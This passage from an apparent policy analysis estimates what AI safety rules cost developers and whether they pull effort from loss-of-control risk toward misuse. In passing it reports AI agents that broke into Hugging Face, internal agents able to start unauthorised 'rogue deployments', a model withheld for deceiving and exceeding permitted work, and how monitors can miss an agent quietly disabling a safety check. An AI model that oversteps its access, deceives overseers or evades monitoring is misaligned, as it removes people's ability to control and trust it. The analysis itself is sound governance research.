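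Minimum requirements work differently from rewards for results. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows in its own model that a minimum below what companies already do changes nothing. A minimum therefore has the most effect where companies were voluntarily doing the least, which could well be loss of control. If the company in the example had started with 80 units on misuse and 20 on loss of control, a minimum of 40 for each would have moved it to 60 and 40, whereas rewards for visible results would have moved it to 90 and 10.

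The second of these models assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for loss of control. Regulators can count staff, days and computing hours without being able to judge the results, so a minimum on resources is easier to enforce than a minimum on safety. A resource minimum would stop a company from giving the work too few resources, but could not ensure that the work was done well. The EU Code's suggestion of at least 20 business days for most evaluations is a mild version of such a minimum.

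Shared duties weaken the trade-off by rewarding work that helps with both risks. Suppose the company starts by dividing 100 units of effort equally among work on misuse alone, work on loss of control alone, and shared work such as protecting model weights. If the law rewards only shared work, that work grows to 67 units and each specialised kind falls to 17, so the total that helps with loss of control rises from 67 units to 83. But if the regulator can also check and reward work on misuse alone, the company puts 44 units into that work, 44 into shared work and 11 into loss of control alone, and the total that helps with loss of control falls from 67 to 56. Shared duties therefore only partly offset the shift towards misuse work when a law also contains misuse duties that are easy to check.

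Vague duties could encourage or discourage extra compliance work. A company that is slightly unsure what the law requires has a reason to do too much, since some extra testing costs less than a finding of breach. If the duty is so vague that extra work barely changes the chance of such a finding, the company no longer has that reason. Duties on loss of control are probably closer to the second case, because the rules give little detail on how much work is enough. Stix and colleagues worry that the lack of a workable definition of loss of control could encourage people to "cry wolf" about events that fall short of it. Staff would then have to write more reports, which would not necessarily lead to better safeguards.

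Companies can also reduce the pull towards misuse work by organising work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should make each task one person's responsibility and put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer could do this by giving its loss-of-control team a separate budget, so that a manager worried about next month's filter test could not borrow its researchers. Measure 8.2 of the EU Code leaves that choice to the company.

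## What it costs to comply for each risk

In the example with 100 units of effort, a unit of work cost the same for either risk. In practice the costs differ and can change fast. The filters that Anthropic uses to catch requests for weapon recipes added about 24% to computing costs in early 2025, while a newer version adds about 1%. When protection gets cheaper, a company can spend less on preventing misuse and still be better protected against it, so spending is a poor guide to a company's priorities.

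A compliance cost is what a company spends only because a law requires it. If a developer would run a filter anyway, the money it spends on the filter is not a compliance cost.

### Published estimates

None of the estimates below gives separate costs for misuse and loss of control, and most come from people arguing that a law was cheap or expensive to comply with.

California's legislature estimated what SB 53 would cost the state, but not what it would cost developers. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025), the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that on outside consultants and eight staff. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee's analysis quotes one of the bill's sponsors, the Secure AI Project, which called the duties on large companies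 "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Late amendments make this claim more believable, even though a sponsor would be expected to make it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the act, a system card also counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information, so a company that already publishes a 200-page system card may need to add only a few pages.

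In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), a critic of New York's RAISE Act, asked several leading language models to read the June 2025 draft and estimate how many hours of work it would create for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is weak evidence, since the models had no compliance records and disagreed widely. The draft also required third-party audits, which the final act does not. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, expected that most companies would have to change little.

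The hours cost little at ordinary wages. AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's article, cites an official impact assessment of privacy rules that used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers. At that wage, the first year of compliance would cost between $60,000 and $158,000. Frontier developers pay their researchers several times as much, but even at $250 an hour, the highest estimate of hours would cost about $700,000, or 0.14% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category.

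The most detailed estimate for Europe is older than the law. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced Article 28b, a strict European Parliament draft of the rules for general-purpose models. It put the cost at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model, with the lowest percentage for the largest models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the parts add up to about €1.4 million:

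- €644,000 for internal evaluation. The starting point was five extra staff for three months on a model of 10^24 operations, and each tenfold increase in computing power lengthened the work by a third.
- €410,000 for external evaluation. Few commercial prices existed, so the analysts asked experts and looked at costs in other regulated industries.
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system. Most of this comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, which priced such systems for companies selling high-risk AI products.

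The estimate is meant to count only work beyond the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) that developers already did. But the percentages are low partly because the investment they are measured against includes the full purchase price of the chips, about €1.4 billion for the largest model. If a company rented computing power or used the same chips for several models, it would invest less in each model, and compliance would be a larger share of that investment. The Future Society was also campaigning for stricter rules and concluded that its figures supported them.

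The Code gives no estimate of compliance costs. In a recital published by the European Commission, signatories recognise that assessing and mitigating systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources". The recitals also include some ways to save money, such as sharing evaluation methods and reusing earlier assessments that are still appropriate. For the regulator, the drafting chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total implementing the Act.

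### What the rules add to existing work

Anthropic's filters show how hard it is to identify a compliance cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described the first version in February 2025. The EU published the final Code in July 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Anthropic may have expected regulators to ask for something similar, but no duty in either text can have been the direct reason for building the filters.

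A law can still make a voluntary cost compulsory. If a company's framework promises a filter, SB 53 requires the company to keep that promise until it changes the framework. The filter becomes a compliance cost on the day the company would otherwise have switched it off to save money. Outsiders cannot identify that day, and the company's accounts would not show it.

The next table separates what the rules in force require from the way each cost behaves.

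| Work | What the rules in force require | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift trial | The Code accepts it as one method among several | Once for each major advance in capability |
| Red-teaming of filters | The Code requires safeguards to withstand attack | Once per model, and again when the filters change |
| Input and output filters | The Code lists them as an example of a safeguard | Grows with customers' use |
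| Vetted access | The Code lists it as an example | Grows with the number of applicants |
| Alignment assessment | The Code requires an evaluation for loss of control but leaves the method open | Once per model, with updates |
| Monitoring of internal agents | SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages risk from internal use, and to follow the description | Grows with the company's own use of agents |
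| Isolated test environments | The Code requires them or an equivalent | Mostly one-off, plus upkeep |
| Outside review | The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions, but not access to internal systems | Once per model, or continuous |
| Weight security | The EU Act and the Code require it; SB 53 requires a description that the developer follows | Mostly fixed |
| Reports and governance | The Code and SB 53 both require them | Partly fixed, partly per model and per incident |

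Filters cost more to run as paying customers send more requests, but those requests also bring in revenue. Monitoring costs rise as a company gives more work to its own agents, which may save money or speed up research but brings in no fees. A finance department looking for savings could easily treat filters as a cost of sales and monitoring as overhead.

### Prices for misuse work

Filters have the best public cost data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. It also made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests, or 3.8 million per billion.

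Anthropic first tried to improve its filter by having it read the question and the answer together, because some attackers had used code words, such as calling a chemical ingredient a "food flavoring". This more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but required 50% more computing, which raised costs further. The company then added a check that runs first and needs much less computing. The check examines patterns in the internal calculations Claude already performs to answer, and sends only suspicious exchanges to the filter.

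*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its combined system costs one-fortieth as much as using the question-and-answer filter on everything. The system adds roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. If a company spent $1 billion a year on computing for customers, the first version would have added $237 million to that bill, and the new one would add $10 million.

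Anthropic had commercial reasons to save that money even without a law. It said the old filters made its models more expensive to use and frustrated customers. The 1% also covers only the running cost. The company's testers spent more than 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to break the new system, and found one serious weakness. At $250 an hour, the testing would cost about $425,000. Attackers keep finding new methods, so a company probably has to repeat some of this work for every major version.

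A biological uplift trial has no standard price because designs vary so much. In the cheapest kind, two groups of volunteers take a written exam, and only one group can use the model. In a more convincing trial, the volunteers grow cells or handle harmless microbes in a laboratory for weeks, which requires benches, supervisors and biosafety approval. The price also depends on the number of volunteers. If the model raises the success rate from 10% to 15%, a trial with 20 people in each group will very probably miss the effect. Detecting it requires several hundred people in each group.

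Vetted access can be expensive to run even if it is cheap to set up. When a virologist asks for a version of the model with fewer restrictions, the company has to check her employer and her reasons, and check again if she changes jobs. It could also lose sales to customers who give up waiting. Nearly all of these costs come from misuse risk, although a list of verified users could also help trace a misbehaving agent to the account that started it.

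### Prices for loss-of-control work

The Code's guide of 20 business days gives a starting point for estimating the cost of an alignment assessment. At $2,000 per person per day, a team of five would cost about $200,000. Giving each of the four specified risks the same time and staff would cost about $800,000 in total.

The same amount of testing time may produce less evidence about loss-of-control risk than about misuse risk. A team testing for biological knowledge can reuse most of last year's questions, but a team testing for deception may have to build a new set of realistic situations each time because newer models are better at recognising tests. The Future Society made a related point in 2023, when it gave larger models longer evaluations partly because they tended to be less predictable and less well aligned. It added one third more time for each tenfold rise in computing power, but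 that figure was a guess.

Monitoring internal agents resembles filtering in that a second system reads what the first one does, so its cost could vary almost as widely as filtering's. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic calculated that using the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise running costs by about 25%, and found that reusing the larger model's own computations could be far cheaper. The cheaper method may not work as well for agents, because a monitor has to detect when an ordinary-looking change to a file has switched off a safety check, whereas a filter looks for a fairly fixed list of dangerous subjects.

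People also have to read a monitor's warnings. If 10,000 agents each complete 20 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one task in 1,000, staff will have to read 200 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, or more than six full-time people. A company can save money by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real cases.

Outside reviews have cost little so far because they have been small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which outside evaluators worked inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices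 investigating agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though these were often unreliable.

Three weeks of one evaluator's time would cost about $30,000 at the same daily rate. The developer's larger burdens are probably the staff time spent answering the evaluator's questions and the risks of leaked trade secrets or an embarrassing finding. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company contact to save time. They also recommend continuous reviews with a detailed public report at least every quarter, which would cost far more than either pilot.

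Neither the Code nor any of the three state laws requires this kind of access. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to it voluntarily, so its cost is not a compliance cost today. The Code does require outside evaluators, but remote access to the model is usually enough for them. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and some of what companies now spend on voluntary reviews might help them prepare for it.

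### Shared costs

For most developers, securing model weights is probably the largest cost common to both risks. They would pay most of it even without regulation, because a competitor with a stolen copy could sell the same product without having paid to train the model.

Reporting and governance cost less, but a larger share of their cost comes from the law. Companies need staff to track three sets of state rules, answer the AI Office, write summaries of internal-use assessments for California and run the anonymous reporting channel for employees. Differences between the laws add work. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York adds a registration scheme requiring corporate information and gives regulators power to write further rules. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents also requires staff who can respond on weekends.

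Few companies bear these costs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a business that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's act. A small developer that trains a single frontier model can't spread the cost of lawyers and incident staff over many models, as a large one can. It may have to hire its first compliance officer before it has written any tests for deception.

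### An illustrative budget for one release

The example budget below covers one frontier model for its first year on the market and is not an estimate for any company. A dagger (†) marks every assumed number. Each staff member costs $500,000† a year, or $2,000 a working day and $250 an hour, and one euro counts as one dollar†. The Future Society's highest salary, for a research scientist, was €424,906 in 2023. The staff rate may therefore be too low for senior researchers today, and it is probably too high for compliance officers.

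| Work | Low, $ million | High, $ million | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| **Misuse only** | **2.4** | **18.8** | |
| Biological uplift trial | 0.2 | 3.0 | 40† volunteers at $1,000† and 80† staff days; or 200† at $5,000† and 1,000† staff days |
| Red-teaming of filters | 0.1 | 0.4 | 500† hours; or Anthropic's 1,700 |
| Outside evaluators | 0.1 | 0.4 | The Future Society's lowest and highest figures, all counted as misuse† |
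| Filters | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1% of $100 million† or $1 billion† in computing for customers |
| Vetted access | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2† or 10† staff |
| **Loss of control only** | **1.5** | **14.4** | |
| Alignment assessment | 0.2 | 2.4 | 5† people for 20 days; or 20† people for 60† days |
| Monitoring, computing | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1%† of $50 million† or $500 million† in computing for internal agents |
| Monitoring, staff | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1† or 6† people |
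| Isolated test environments | 0.2 | 2.0 | 100† or 1,000† staff days |
| Outside review | 0.1 | 2.0 | One evaluator and one† company contact for three weeks; or three† evaluators and one† contact for a year |
| **Shared** | **3.4** | **27.0** | |
| Weight security | 2.0 | 20.0 | 4† or 40† staff |
| Reports and documentation | 0.4 | 2.0 | The Future Society's €360,000; or 4† staff |
| Governance, legal and incident staff | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2† or 10† staff |
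| **Total** | **7.3** | **60.2** | |

The totals are between 0.4% and 3% of the €2 billion that The Future Society calculated for building a model of 10^26 operations. They are several times The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs, mainly because they include work that companies would do anyway.

Whether misuse appears to get most of the money depends heavily on how an accountant treats the shared costs:

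| Treatment of shared costs | Misuse share, low | Misuse share, high |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 62% | 57% |
| Split them equally | 56% | 54% |
| Count them all as misuse | 79% | 76% |
| Count them all as loss of control | 33% | 31% |

Depending on how they divide shared costs, a critic and a defender of the rules could report that misuse gets a third of the same budget or more than three quarters. Splitting shared costs equally seems the fairest default, since most of the shared work would be necessary for either risk alone. But if a company designed its security only against human attackers, it would be more accurate to count most of the security cost as misuse.

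The price of automated checking matters even more. If filters had the 23.7% overhead of the first ones, misuse would account for 94% of the unshared costs in both cases. If filters stayed at 1% and monitoring of internal agents cost 25%, the misuse share would fall to 15% in the low case and 12% in the high case. These differences reflect the price of the checking technology, not how much the company cares about each risk.

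The budget also has to exclude anything the developer would pay for without the law. If the developer in the low case already paid for everything except outside evaluators for either risk, alignment assessment, the reports and the governance staff, its compliance cost is $1.8 million, of which $0.1 million is for misuse alone and $0.3 million for loss of control alone. If it instead already assessed alignment but had no filters, uplift trials or red-teaming, its compliance cost rises to $2.9 million, with $1.4 million for misuse alone and $0.1 million for loss of control alone. The same law would therefore shift spending slightly toward loss of control at the first company and strongly toward misuse at the second.

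In the high case, an alignment assessment costs $2.4 million, which is more than California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation but less than New York's $3 million for a repeated one. A company that considered only fines could save money by skipping the assessment, especially if it doubted that anyone would notice.

### Delay as a cost

A delayed launch can cost more than all of this work. If a new model would add $10 million† a week to profits, a six-week delay costs $60 million, about as much as the whole budget in the high case. The two best-known safety delays of autumn 2026 were mainly about loss of control, and the companies presented both as their own decisions.

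OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested whether it stayed within the work it was permitted to do, and the other whether it honestly reported what it had done.

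Two rules could in principle have required OpenAI to hold the model back. The Code forbids signatories to proceed with a model if they find its risks unacceptable, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Either rule would apply only if the results failed a criterion OpenAI had set for itself, and the company has not publicly said that they did. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says the decision seems to have been unilateral. Jackson approves of it but thinks a private company should not be the one making it.

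Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's life. In November, it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of the company's model weights, and the security work applies to both risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, lists its steps as voluntary and unilateral. He said that no incident had prompted the delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

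The rules in force did not require this delay either. The Code asks for only quick tests during training, and SB 53 sets no standard of alignment that a company must meet before it starts training. Amodei's proposals for new legislation include a duty to assess risks each time a company begins training a frontier model or using one internally, which suggests that current law does not already impose that duty.

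Estimates of the delay's impact depend on what one measures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calculates that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, because a company can lose a good part of its commercial lead without slowing AI progress much.

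The cost of the staff involved may be easier to estimate. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other safety work. At $500,000† each, 100 people cost $50 million a year, over three times the entire high-case budget for loss of control alone. Six weeks would cost about $6 million. Either way, no law required the move, and it could easily outweigh any pull from regulation in the other direction.

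Companies have also delayed models voluntarily over misuse. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The main reason was probably the model's hacking ability. On the day it announced the training delay, the company also said it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

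Under the strict definition, the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models in June count as a compliance cost, but the six weeks in the autumn do not. The delays over alignment depended on the judgement of a few executives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns of that kind and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

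Amodei's proposals would make some of that delay compulsory. One would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. For a company that depends on its own models for research, the wait could cost far more than all its budgeted testing and reporting, and nearly all of that cost would come from addressing loss-of-control risk.

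## What developers' frameworks and model reports show

Developers do not publish what they spend on each risk, so the budget for one release depends on assumptions. They do publish frameworks and model reports, and enough of these predate the rules to allow a rough before-and-after comparison. If regulation draws work toward misuse, the newer documents should contain more about weapons and hacking, or less about loss of control, than the older ones.

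### Frameworks when the rules were new

By December 2025, four months after the EU's duties took effect and just before California's did, twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the dangers that each one covers, which gives these totals:

| Danger | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---:|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
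| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research or self-improvement | 6 |
| Misalignment, loss of control or self-replication | 4 |
| At least one of the previous two rows | 8 |

In automated AI research, a model does the work of improving AI. This is partly a loss-of-control risk, because people might be unable to check what the model builds. But a company can set a threshold for it without assessing whether the model would deceive anyone.

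Every framework covers some kind of misuse. Meta, the Emirati company G42, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA list neither automated research nor loss of control, although NVIDIA considers a model's level of autonomy when it rates risk.

METR also found three elements in all twelve frameworks: some form of accountability, a process for updates, and "deployment mitigations", which it defines as measures to prevent unauthorised use of a model's dangerous capabilities. The first two are administrative, so the only kind of safeguard that every company described was a defence against misuse. Eleven companies also promised to secure their model weights, which helps with both risks. METR's list has no separate entry for supervising a model that misbehaves unprompted.

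The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared five companies' frameworks with the EU Code in November 2025. The table combines its findings with METR's record of which companies had set conditions for stopping.

| Framework | Loss of control | CBRN | Cyber | Conditions for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Threshold for self-improvement; long-range autonomy still under research | Thresholds for biological and chemical; the rest under research | Thresholds | Development and release |
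| Anthropic, May 2025 | Threshold for automated AI research | Thresholds | Under evaluation | Development and release |
| Meta, July 2025 | Not covered | Thresholds for chemical and biological | Thresholds | Development and release |
| xAI, August 2025 | One of two main risks | Covered as malicious use | Covered as malicious use | Release only |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Thresholds for automated AI research; exploratory approach to misalignment | Thresholds | Thresholds | Development and release |

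METR recorded the stopping conditions for each framework as a whole, but a condition usually depends on a threshold, so a company without a threshold for loss of control has no condition that would require it to stop for that risk. Meta promised to halt development if a model reached its critical level for hacking or for chemical and biological weapons and the company could not reduce the risk. The promise did not cover a model that evaded its overseers. OpenAI went further for the dangers it tracked, including self-improvement, by requiring safeguards for a model at its "Critical" level even during development.

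Of the five frameworks, only xAI's and Google DeepMind's treated loss of control or misalignment as a risk in its own right. They were also the only two published after the EU's duties began. However, both companies had already discussed the subject in versions they published in February 2025, when the Code was still a draft, so the Code may not explain the difference.

The emphasis on misuse therefore predates the rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) states that the company's voluntary policy had so far come into force mainly to address serious misuse by humans. Companies also copied misuse safeguards from one another, though no law required them to. Anthropic reports that some competitors adopted filters against bioweapons similar to its own.

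### What Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, a voluntary one and one written to satisfy the law. Comparing one company's two frameworks avoids many of the differences that make comparisons between companies unreliable.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control, and sets out a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document for practices that go beyond or differ from what the law requires.

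The two documents now cover different dangers. According to Anthropic, the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. Most of these are misuse risks, whereas two of the three dangers in the voluntary policy relate to loss of control, so the compliance framework leans further toward misuse than Anthropic's own priorities do. However, the compliance framework did not remove loss of control from either document, and Anthropic may have felt free to leave cyber offence out of its voluntary policy because the compliance framework already covered it.

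At OpenAI, the legal document gives loss of control more prominence than the voluntary one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May 2026, covers the Code's four specified systemic risks and has a set of tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | CBRN | Loss of control |
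|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little advantage over public sources, or minor help to experts | Completes well-defined coding tasks; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion |

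The upper two CBRN tiers repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" levels of the 2025 framework. OpenAI therefore had little new to write about biological weapons, but had to extend its loss-of-control tiers well beyond self-improvement. If writing time were the only resource that mattered, the rules would have shifted more of it toward loss of control.

The loss-of-control tiers are much less settled than the CBRN tiers. OpenAI calls them "exploratory", except for the part on self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially. They also combine two abilities, so it is unclear where OpenAI would place a model that writes software as well as an expert but is bad at hiding its mistakes. Tier 3 depends partly on how good the monitoring is, so a better monitor could move the same model down a tier. A company with a poor monitor might not know that its model had reached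 tier 3.

OpenAI applies the same stopping rule to every risk. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. The framework does not tie specific safeguards to specific tiers, even for CBRN. It applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. Its listed methods for deciding whether more safeguards are needed mostly involve monitoring after launch. Like the Code's timing rules, this suits misuse better than loss of control.

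Harmful manipulation gets even less attention than loss of control. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still developing an approach to manipulation, which it prefers to address by monitoring models in use. The legal framework is therefore most developed for CBRN and cyber offence, where OpenAI already had thresholds, rather than for misuse as a whole.

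Some of the wording in OpenAI's 2026 document comes directly from the statutes. The company's 2025 framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute. The 2026 document uses California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with California's list of crimes, so it includes a model that commits extortion on its own, even if a gang gave it the task. Anyone counting OpenAI's tests by risk would have to decide whether to classify them by the company's label or by whether a person intended the harm.

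A company can produce wording like this with little effort. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that anyone may copy, and it marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53. A developer could quickly adopt its definition of loss of control without assigning anyone to test for it. A model reaches the template's sample tier for hacking if it can solve half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that the template may not comply fully and does not think it reduces risk to an acceptable level.

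### Reasons in the changelogs

A changelog can provide better evidence of why a company changed its framework than a comparison of dates, because the company has to give its reasons. The Code requires signatories to record how and why they changed their frameworks, and SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes.

It seems safe to conclude that the law caused Anthropic and OpenAI to publish their compliance frameworks' tiers for loss of control in this form. Anthropic wrote that its document would serve as the compliance framework for SB 53 and other requirements. OpenAI describes its own as a governance document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and its legal department oversees the updates.

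Developers have done their more substantial work on loss of control mostly because of voluntary commitments. Bowman and colleagues described their October 2025 report, which assessed whether Anthropic's models might act against the company, as practice for obligations under Anthropic's own policy, although the EU's duties already applied by then. The February 10, 2026 entry in Anthropic's public log also starts from a requirement in that policy, one that applies once models cross a threshold for automated AI research. The sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) reviewed is dated the next day.

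Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with what it called a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced regular risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and a procedure for external review. It also separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 8. The log entry for version 3.0 does not cite a law as the reason for the rewrite. On March 24, less than three months after SB 53's whistleblower protections took effect, Anthropic widened the channels for reporting breaches of the policy. The law may have played a part, but the log entry for that change cites no law, and Anthropic gave consistency with version 3.0 as its reason.

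In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI gives the revised policy a mixed review. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A compliance framework could limit that damage. Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments.

### Signatories and non-signatories

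In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the Code's signatories covered loss-of-control risk better than other developers, as would be expected if the Code made companies take the risk more seriously. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had each signed at least the Safety and Security chapter, and all four frameworks covered automated research, self-improvement, misalignment or loss of control. Meta had not signed and covered none of these. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and the institute found no published framework from either company.

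If the three companies without coverage were drawn at random from the seven, there would be a one-in-35 chance that they matched the three non-signatories. But DeepSeek and Alibaba published nothing on misuse either, so their lack of coverage is little evidence of how companies balance the two risks. Excluding them leaves four signatories and Meta, and the probability of a match by chance rises to one in five.

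The bigger difficulty is that the companies chose whether to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had published the frameworks in the comparison before the Code was final. A company that already had a threshold for automated research would need fairly little work to meet the loss-of-control duties, while one without a threshold would need more and might not sign. The same pattern would then appear even if signing had changed nothing. The companies' frameworks also influenced the laws. Anthropic says the principles behind its own and other companies' policies informed early legislation, and GovAI agrees that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for regulation.

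Non-signatories are not a clean comparison group because the EU's binding duties apply to them too, and SB 53 applies to both Meta and OpenAI. A better test would compare many similar developers that came under a rule years apart, but only a handful of companies train models at this level, and they came under the main rules within months of each other.

Meta's behaviour in 2026 also shows how little a framework can reveal about practice. Its July 2025 framework left out loss of control and it had not signed the Code, but it took part in one of the more searching outside studies of that risk. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarises this pilot study by METR, lists Meta as a participant alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study covered a month from mid-February 2026 and assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start "rogue deployments", meaning copies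 that run without the company's permission. METR analysed 44 incidents of misalignment and concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust.

### How firm the commitments are

A framework can cover a risk without committing the company to do anything about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what the twelve companies had committed to. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

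Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by using practices that already exist.

Stelling and colleagues found that nearly all the companies were weak in three areas: identifying unknown risks, defining how much risk is tolerable, and reducing loss-of-control risk. They describe mitigations for loss of control as "vastly underdeveloped" and report that companies typically offer open research directions instead of safeguards. For misuse, companies could cite familiar measures in their frameworks, such as input and output filters.

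*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's April 2025 version. The post praises OpenAI for addressing misaligned models inside the company much more prominently than before, but finds the safeguards against them underspecified and inadequate. Neither the Code nor SB 53 can have created this weakness, because the final Code was almost three months away and SB 53 was still going through the legislature. The "exploratory" tiers of 2026 suggest that the rules had not removed it either.

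Stelling and colleagues also criticise vague wording that affects both risks. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it is often unclear who can veto a release. Several judge their own risk partly by what competitors do, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can stop without a precise rule, but an outsider could not have predicted this from the tiers.

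The scores measure only whether a commitment appears in a document, not its quality or whether the company keeps it, and they involve judgement. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same people, and companies may have good reasons not to run an AI laboratory like a nuclear plant. The finding on loss of control is more robust than the exact percentages because it rests on what the frameworks leave out.

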